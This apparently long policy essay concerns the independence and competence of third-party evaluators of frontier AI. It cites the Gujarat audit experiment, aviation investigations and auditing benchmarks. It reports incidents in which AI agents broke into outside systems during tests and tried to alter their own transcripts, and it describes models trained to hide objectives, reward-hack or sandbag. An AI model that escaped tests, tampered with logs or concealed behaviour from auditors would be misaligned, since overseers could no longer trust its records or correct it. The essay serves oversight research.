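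Nobody has published a table like this for the 2026 incidents, but parts of one can be pieced together. Anthropic says none of its models deliberately tried to escape the test. If so, closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents. A better model would have helped less, since even the internal research model broke into a company before it stopped. Anthropic's description therefore fits how the break-ins started, but not how long Opus 4.7 kept going.

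OpenAI ran something close to the experiment by accident. The company removed the agents' access in early July, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests with the same model. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuilt service was ready on 8 July, and the agents were back on the internet with a new message board the same day. This is strong evidence that the model mattered and that patching individual weaknesses was not enough.

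Weaker safeguards may have contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Tom's Guide adds that, in OpenAI's tests, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. This is useful evidence about how several causes may have combined, but it comes from OpenAI itself, and METR's agreement did not cover safeguards.

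An outsider would need the model to repeat the test. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model that led the attack, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This is a sensible way to treat a dangerous model, but it prevents the most informative experiment. Letting outsiders test a supervised copy on a sealed network would be a reasonable compromise.

The investigator would also need to run the reconstruction many times, because a model can behave differently on each run. If a failure happens in 0.5% of runs, it takes about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A model that can tell it is in a reconstruction may also behave better than it did the first time.

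### How aviation investigates crashes

Air accident investigators routinely deal with joint causes. After Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. A repair shop had miscalibrated a sensor, which this report would call an implementation error. Because of a missing record, the investigators couldn't confirm that the mechanics who fitted the sensor to the aircraft had tested it properly afterwards.

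But Boeing had also given the aircraft software that could push its nose down based on that one sensor's reading, and had assumed that pilots would respond in time. Regulators had accepted the safety argument despite this gap. A working sensor would have saved the flight, but anyone who blamed only the sensor would have missed a fault that every other 737 MAX shared. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later.

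The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents. It is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the aviation regulator, and can legally compel people to hand over evidence. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides the probable cause. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it less risky to be candid.

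AI has nothing like this. METR was able to investigate because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI chose which dates it could examine and could redact non-public information from its report. METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have this worry, because it wouldn't need an invitation.

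It would also matter for incidents that nobody announces. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or confirmed what happened. Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its systems and disclosed it before OpenAI did, so OpenAI's silence might not have kept that incident hidden, but Anthropic's probably would have. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to evaluate companies' safety frameworks. As they describe it, the bill would provide something like the inspectors who certify aircraft, who are useful but don't do the same job as crash investigators.

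AI investigators can often read a model's written reasoning, an advantage that air crash investigators don't have with pilots. But unlike pilots, who can't rewrite the flight recorder, OpenAI's agents put considerable effort into finding out how to alter their transcripts. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI agents as security-critical infrastructure. For an investigator, that would mean logs that the agents can't reach and a copy of the original safety case that the developer can't change.

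## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in one way and dependent on it in another. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026). But it could investigate only because OpenAI had invited it. It therefore helps to ask separately who owns an evaluator, who pays it, what other business it does with the developer, who selects it, where its staff have worked or hope to work, and what the developer can do to it after an unfavorable report.

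### How a finding can bend without fraud

Suppose an evaluator gives the company's software agent 3,000 test tasks, and in three of the logs it is unclear whether data reached an unapproved site. If all three are leaks, the agent leaked in 1 task in 1,000, and the test doesn't support the company's claim of a lower rate. If they are glitches in the test software, the agent leaked nothing. A conscientious evaluator could decide either way, so even a slight preference for one answer can determine the result.

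A developer that owns the evaluator can create that preference by choosing its managers and setting its budget. The prospect of a sale might do the same, because an evaluator hoping for an offer would have a reason to please the developer. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four evaluators in its November pilot, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour.

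Payment can affect an evaluator's independence even when the fee doesn't depend on the findings, because the evaluator usually wants another contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

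An evaluator can earn more from other work for a developer than from the evaluation. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived without it. The partners in Houston who handled the account had much more to lose, which suggests that an evaluator's size does little to protect its independence if the people doing the work depend on the client.

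A developer's choice of evaluator can bias the result even when every evaluator is honest and indifferent to money. Suppose two of five evaluators would sincerely classify the three logs as leaks. A developer that knows their reputations can hire one of the other three. It can also influence who does the work within the organisation it hires. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible checks, but a company could also use its veto to keep out a difficult person.

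Staff who move between evaluators and developers bring friendships, habits of thought and sometimes shares with them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of AI companies usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed, so an evaluator's staff may profit if the company they are evaluating does well. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year may also not want a reputation there for being difficult about small details. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in the protocols for its pilot.

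A developer can also punish an evaluator by suing it, cutting off its access or not inviting it back. An evaluator that expects this may soften its wording or avoid the most sensitive subjects. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo and colleagues changed several of the arrangements at once for a random half of the factories.

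Starting in 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

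Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements, because plants that reported paying anything paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The plants in the treatment group got a different kind of audit:

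| | Ordinary audits (240 plants) | Reformed audits (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | 20% of readings |

In a back-check, staff from an independent engineering college visited the plant unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew back-checks might happen but not at which plants. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

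Near the end, the researchers also secretly back-checked some of the ordinary audits. In those audits, 29% of readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked odd. Auditors at plants in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which implies a rate of about 6%.

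Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully at plants in the treatment group, where someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work. So the improvement apparently didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was modest, but it came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear the regulator's harshest penalties.

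The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, and they argue that the reforms depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks. Even with back-checks, an auditor could still get more work by being known as lenient if assignment weren't random.

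### What could carry over to AI

Central payment could be adapted to AI fairly easily, since a fund could pay AI evaluators just as it could pay pollution auditors. The fee would have to cover the cost of doing the work properly, because the cheap audits in Gujarat skimped on it.

Someone other than the developer could also choose the evaluator, but choosing at random would be harder. The Gujarat researchers could draw on dozens of audit firms with similar skills, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they aren't interchangeable. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. An outside body could still choose among these organisations on merit, which would prevent the developer from picking a lenient one.

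Back-checks would work for some tests. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the 3,000 tasks on the same version of the agent, and would probably notice if the first team had skipped some or miscounted the leaks. A back-check of a judgement is much weaker. Two teams can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, but they have no instrument for measuring the probability of a rare disaster. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team might only teach them to guess what that team will say.

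The effect on pollution depended on a regulator that could fine a plant or cut off its water and electricity. In autumn 2026, no one had comparable power to act on AI evaluators' findings, so more honest reports might not make developers behave better.

The auditors in Gujarat also often made numbers up, and someone who knowingly reports a false number can stop once they no longer benefit from lying. An AI evaluator's bias may be less deliberate. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial, however hard they try. Better incentives might do less to correct an evaluator who sincerely believes that the three logs are glitches. This is a good reason to decide who will judge ambiguous evidence before anyone has seen it.

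### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to bring evaluators into their companies, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several heads of evaluation organisations, all in a personal capacity. The letter asks for at least five things:

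1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them in a way that depends on what they find. They should control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Companies should take in several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
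3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, subject only to limited redactions.
4. Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by leaving them without funding.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

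These conditions deal well with ownership, other business and retaliation. The letter says less about staff who move between companies and evaluators, although its rule on disclosing conflicts would presumably cover them. It also lets a developer choose and pay its evaluator, provided the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is too lenient, because an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the client to hire it again.

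The rule against other business is a good one, but some of the signatories have a stake in it. They run organisations that compete for this work, and the rule excludes consulting firms more often than nonprofits.

OpenAI's November pilot falls short of the fifth condition. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI decides whether to grant more. To compensate, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and gave each of them different terms. The magazine discloses a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

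### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, on the day the letter came out. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluations.

The letter would permit that payment if it didn't depend on the findings, but the rest of the relationship seems unlikely to meet the first condition. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture offers its clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity product launched with Anthropic. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was dangerous to use at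 work, the finding could hurt their own company's sales.

In Accenture's favour, its evaluators know how businesses use AI, which may help them design realistic tests. The deal is also not exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic will bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. A firm that evaluated several developers might care more about its reputation for rigour than about any one of them, though having many other clients did not keep Andersen rigorous.

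None of this is evidence that Accenture has softened a finding. But readers should treat its findings rather like a developer's own, and give more weight to a report of a serious fault than to a report that finds no faults.

### METR's donors

METR relies on donations. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. According to Tom's Guide, METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

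Refusing developers' money doesn't satisfy every critic. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This is an important safeguard, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism because it doesn't cover investors or ordinary employees. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic could benefit if METR judged Anthropic leniently or its competitors harshly.

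METR's reviews are some evidence that it has not been lenient with Anthropic, since one led the company to correct its report and another disputed the company's verdict. A list of METR's large donors and their stakes in AI companies would be better evidence, because readers could then compare METR's findings with its donors' interests.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on people inside the company who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three employees who worked on safety. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

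Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that other employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

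OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also mentions a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. The company denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns and says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. It did not publish details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

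Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies have to protect secrets, and a serious breach could justify a dismissal, but a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could make the same statement. OpenAI (2024) adopted a policy that bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but that doesn't help if the two sides disagree about why the dismissals happened. Someone both sides trusted could read the investigation file and say whether it supported OpenAI's account.

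Evaluators could lose information whichever side is right. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. An employee who is unsure what counts as sensitive will probably say less to an evaluator. The terms of the November pilot may add to this problem. NPR reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with bad news may not want the company to know they are talking to evaluators.

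The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to allow candid one-on-one conversations, but its protection from retaliation covers only the evaluators.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut ties with METR, but OpenAI has not done so. In November it announced plans for two more assessments with METR, though on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

### Who should pay?

Having the developer pay the evaluator is the quickest arrangement, and Anthropic chose it for Accenture because it considered the work urgent. Anthropic also says there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

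Donations remove the developer's direct control over the money, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and small to support the whole field. Donors also choose which risks to fund, and may lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding nothing wrong.

Koivula and Tlaie instead propose a common fund that would both select and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for the top companies at 2025 investment levels. By comparison, Anthropic's plans for its work with Accenture average at least $200 million a year, so the proposed fund might be too small to attract the most ambitious evaluators.

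They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could start the fund, but want an independent nonprofit to run it. Independent management is essential because developers, although they compete with one another, all have an interest in evaluators who aren't too strict. If developers jointly controlled the fund, they could choose lenient evaluators. Even with an independent manager, a developer could threaten to stop contributing.

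A levy would prevent that, because the law would require every frontier developer to pay. American public companies already pay a compulsory fee that supports the body overseeing their auditors. But the evaluators would then have to worry about politicians, who could cut the levy or direct the money towards organisations they favour.

Insurers might pay for evaluations because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. This association was the forerunner of the TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will offer AI developers cheaper cover in return for credible evaluations. But unlike a boiler explosion, a failure in a widely used model could cause losses in many places at once. If those losses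 would bankrupt an insurer, it has no financial reason to care how much larger they could get. Developers will also buy little insurance unless the law makes them liable for the harm, so Koivula and Tlaie call for stronger liability rules.

A levy seems closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, as long as the body that spends the money also chooses the evaluators. A levy needs legislation, so a pooled fund would be a useful start in the meantime.

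### The cost of keeping insiders out

Strict independence requirements could exclude the people who know the most about frontier models, because many of them learned how the models work by building them. A ban on former employees of AI companies, for example, would have excluded METR's founder, Beth Barnes.

An evaluator is useful only if it finds faults and reports them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of former insiders finds 90% of serious faults but plays down one in five of those, so it reports 72%. A team of outsiders finds only 50% but reports them all. The public is better off with the insiders, even though they are biased. If the insiders played down half of what they found, they would report only 45%, and the outsiders would be slightly better.

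The public can't see how much a team plays down, which is a reason to try removing the pressures on experts before excluding the experts themselves. Some evidence suggests that this can work. Duflo and colleagues mention a study of a single credit rating agency in which an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them. In Gujarat, the engineers who did the back-checks had plenty of experience with pollution audits, but they came from colleges that weren't allowed to audit the plants in the study, so they had no clients there to please.

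Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies on experts who aren't independent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve much of the aircraft's design on its behalf, partly because it had too few experts of its own. These employees knew the aircraft very well, but Boeing selected, paid and managed them. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in 2020 that kept this system of delegation but required the FAA to approve new employees who do the work and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere.

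AI evaluators could make a similar compromise by hiring former employees of a developer but requiring them to sell their shares and wait before working on that developer's systems. They could also divide the work, so that someone who used to build gateways explains what an ambiguous log might mean, and a colleague with no history at the company decides whether to count it as a leak.

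## How an evaluator's competence can be tested

An evaluator with no ties to the developer is still useless if it can't find faults. Competence means making few errors on the kind of claim under review. An evaluator can err by passing a faulty system (a miss) or failing a sound one (a false alarm).

Both rates determine how much a pass should reassure anyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, the independent evaluator missed 20% of the unsafe systems it tested, and a pass multiplied the odds of safety by 4.5. If it had missed 50%, a pass would have multiplied the odds by only 1.8.

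The rates can also differ a lot between kinds of claims. A team that accurately measures how well a model can hack may be bad at noticing that a gateway forwards data to the wrong place.

### Why credentials are weak evidence

Forensic examiners compare hairs, fingerprints or bite marks from a crime scene with those of a suspect. Many have long experience and work for respected laboratories. In 2002 the FBI used DNA tests to re-examine hairs that its own scientists had matched under a microscope, and found that in 11% of the matches the hairs came from different people. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) cited this result in a 2016 report on how well forensic methods work.

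Two studies measured how often fingerprint examiners, who had a reputation for never being wrong, made false matches. According to the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics*, false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 cases in an FBI study and 1 in 18 in a study by another crime laboratory, rates that PCAST thought would surprise many jurors.

PCAST concluded that experience, certification and accreditation can't replace evidence that a method works. When a method relies on human judgement, researchers have to give examiners cases with known answers and count how often the examiners are right. PCAST calls this a "black-box test".

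AI evaluators also rely on judgement, and they get even less feedback. DNA evidence can expose a forensic examiner's mistake years later, but an evaluator that passes a dangerous model may never find out, because the failures that matter most are rare. Ten years without a known mistake could therefore reflect either skill or luck.

Readers can't necessarily spot a bad evaluation from the report either. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five errors that occurred in its own audit of AI tests, none visible in the final numbers. For example, an audit might reword questions to see whether the model's answers change, and use a simple pattern-matching rule to pick the answer out of each response. If the new wording makes the model phrase its answers differently, the rule may fail to recognise them. The audit would then report that the answers had changed when only their phrasing had.

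### How laboratories do it

Proficiency testing is a standard way to check a laboratory's competence. An organiser prepares samples, sends them to several laboratories, and compares their results with the known contents. If the organiser added a measured amount of lead to some water, a laboratory that reports half that amount has made an error.

ISO/IEC 17043 is the standard for organisations that run these tests. ISO/IEC (2023) intend it to cover inspectors and other bodies as well as laboratories, and judgements as well as measurements. They list uses for the results such as revealing badly trained staff or faulty equipment, checking a laboratory's claims about its own uncertainty, and giving customers more confidence. The organiser must be impartial and must check that the samples are uniform and stable, so that no participant fails because of a faulty sample.

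The correct answer is called the assigned value. An organiser can also calculate a consensus value from the participants' results, but this is riskier because the participants may all use the same bad method.

The AI counterpart is a known-answer test, in which the organiser knows a system's faults but the evaluator doesn't. For the company's software agent, an organiser could set up 60 copies of the whole system and plant a fault in 30 of them. It might connect one copy directly to the internet, add a forwarding site to another's list of approved sites, and train the agent in a third to leak data when it encounters a certain kind of file. It could also plant faults in the paperwork, for example by deleting failed tasks from a log. The evaluator would have to identify the faulty copies without knowing how many there were.

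### Hunting for a hidden objective

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it, an exercise they called an auditing game. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what people wanted. Three teams found it. Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment* reports that the teams' methods included interpreting the model's internal activity, manipulating its prompts, and analysing its training data.

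This was good evidence that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but weak evidence about how often they would. The test had only one objective to find, and a team that finds one hidden fault might miss most others. The teams also can't repeat the test, because they now know the answer.

AI agents can play as often as researchers like, since each attempt starts from scratch. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three agents:

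- An investigator looked for the same hidden objective and found it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.
- A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its tests could tell models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.
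- A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read through many suspicious-looking transcripts to confirm them.

The 42% is the share of attempts that won a single game. Techzine misread it as meaning that the agents could expose up to 42% of hidden behaviours. Anthropic had used that game to develop the investigator, so the figure may overstate the investigator's ability.

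An average score can hide which faults an evaluator misses. A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, doing deliberately poor work on safety research and faking success on programming tests. An evaluator that reliably finds flattery but misses sabotage would have a respectable average score and still be a bad choice for reviewing a safety case about sabotage.

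### Fifty-six models with secrets

One game can't show how well a method works in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models to practise on. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by teaching it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

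The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, so a stronger model might do better. In each attempt, it questioned the target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if another AI judged any guess correct. The agent made 16 attempts on every target model with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue.

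Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse. Giving it summaries of 50 earlier test conversations lowered its success rate to 30.9%, partly because it followed ideas from the summaries instead of exploring for itself. A technique for making the target more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, because targets often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

People should be cautious about judging evaluators by their access or equipment. In the 2025 game, Anthropic's agents relied on tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data, but in *AuditBench*, tools for reading the internals did worse than the best methods that used only the model's text. An evaluator should still ask for deep access, but someone has to measure how well it uses that access.

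*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) reports that lightly retraining a model on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The paper leaves comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

### Counting false alarms

*AuditBench* measures misses but not false alarms. An agent can make nine wrong guesses and one right one and still succeed, but a developer would soon stop reading a list of suspected faults if nine out of ten were imaginary. Every model in the set also has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

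An evaluator's results can look much worse when the test includes harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team classified five models blind. It initially flagged all three harmless models and got one of the five classifications right, then later got two right.

Clean samples are a normal part of a proficiency test, and AI researchers are starting to use them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a company that tested its own verification tool on four families of fault and on 60 clean cases, and reported no false alarms on the clean ones. The company also let strangers rerun a sample of the checks. The paper is positive about the design but points out that the company didn't test the tool on the faults that matter most for AI agents.

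The organiser of an AI test can't be sure that a model is free of faults before planting one, whereas someone adding lead to water can start with clean water. Sheshadri and colleagues say they didn't remove the quirks their original model already had. An evaluator might therefore report a real fault that nobody planted, and lose marks for it. A fair organiser would investigate apparent false alarms before scoring them.

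### How many faults are enough?

Suppose an evaluator finds every planted fault. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero, because it may have been lucky. If it misses a proportion m of faults, and its results on different faults are independent, the chance that it finds all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

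An evaluator with a higher miss rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

| Planted faults, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about ten faults, dividing 3 by the number of faults gives roughly the same answer.

The top row applies to each of the three teams that won Anthropic's game, so a win alone is very weak evidence of what else they would find. For the same number of tests, the bound is higher if the evaluator misses some of the planted behaviours. An agent that finds 7 of 10 has an observed miss rate of 30%, but by the same kind of bound its true miss rate could be as high as 61%.

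Similar faults also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Someone who can spot flattery in one version of a model in *AuditBench* may well spot it in the other three. If so, the 56 models contain something closer to 14 separate faults, and a perfect score limits the miss rate to 19% instead of about 5%.

The formula works for false alarms too. No false alarms in 60 clean cases means that the true rate is probably below 5%.

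All these figures assume that the evaluator gets the same time and access in the test as it does at work. *CleanScore* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It is a method for detecting whether a model does better on a benchmark's published questions than on fresh versions of them, which suggests that the model has memorised the answers. To test the method, its developers planted an advantage of known size in results from GSM8K, a set of maths problems:

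| Questions checked | 2-point advantage detected | 10-point advantage detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 22% | 95% |
| 400 | 43% | 100% |
| 800 | 82% | 100% |

The same method is useless with 100 questions but excellent at finding a large effect with 400. Similarly, an evaluator that earned its reputation in month-long tests might miss a lot when a developer gives it four days.

### Are planted faults too easy?

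The main objection to known-answer tests is that a deliberately planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. There is good evidence for this. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small part of the model in ways that tools can easily read. A fault that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread much more widely through the model.

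How researchers plant a fault also greatly affects how often an investigator finds it. In *AuditBench*, the investigator's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. The rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

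An evaluator can sometimes pass a test by exploiting the way the faults were planted. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that researchers could expose false facts planted with synthetic documents by asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs. This worked because the documents tended to describe those facts as surprising, and the model had learned that too. An evaluator who passed this way would have learned about the organiser's writing style but little about finding faults.

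Organisers can make the tests harder to game. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses suspect models from several families, with behaviours planted by several kinds of training, so that a side effect of one method can't explain all the results. *CatchBench* (2026), which plants faults in records of AI agents' work, proposes checking whether a simple detector can pick out the altered records from traces left by the editing. If it can, an evaluator could also pass the test without recognising the faults themselves. *CatchBench* also requires people to check that the faults are realistic, but reports that the ones it planted haven't yet met that requirement.

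Companies' accidental mistakes, such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests with Irregular, would be a better source of faults. An organiser could rebuild that setup with the details changed and see which evaluators noticed the fault. Developers must also have records of many smaller, unpublished mistakes, which would make good test material if they were willing to share them.

Even an easy test can identify bad evaluators. If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, an evaluator that misses half the planted ones will probably do worse in real work, and nobody should rely on it. A perfect score is harder to interpret, because it can be used to estimate a maximum miss rate only for faults like the ones in the test.

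Another limitation is that most of the published exercises test methods and AI agents rather than the organisations that review frontier models. METR, Apollo Research and Accenture would all be more credible if they published results on a shared set of planted faults, including the ones they missed.

### Comparing evaluators with each other

Evaluators can also estimate how many natural faults they miss, even though nobody knows the full list in advance, by examining the same system separately and comparing their findings. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in the software agent, another finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, so it seems to miss about a third of faults. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to miss about half. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 faults. The teams found 25 together, so about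 5 remain.

Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that whether one team misses a fault is unrelated to whether the other does. If both teams overlook the same subtle faults, which seems likely when they use the same tools, they will underestimate how many remain.

A simpler test is to compare evaluators' verdicts on the same cases. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a project that assembles tests for AI agents and uses an AI auditor to decide which test tasks are good enough to include. It reports that when two different models did this job on 74 tasks, they agreed on 66, or 89%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.747, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would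 have produced agreement on about 57% of the tasks, so 89% is less impressive than it sounds.

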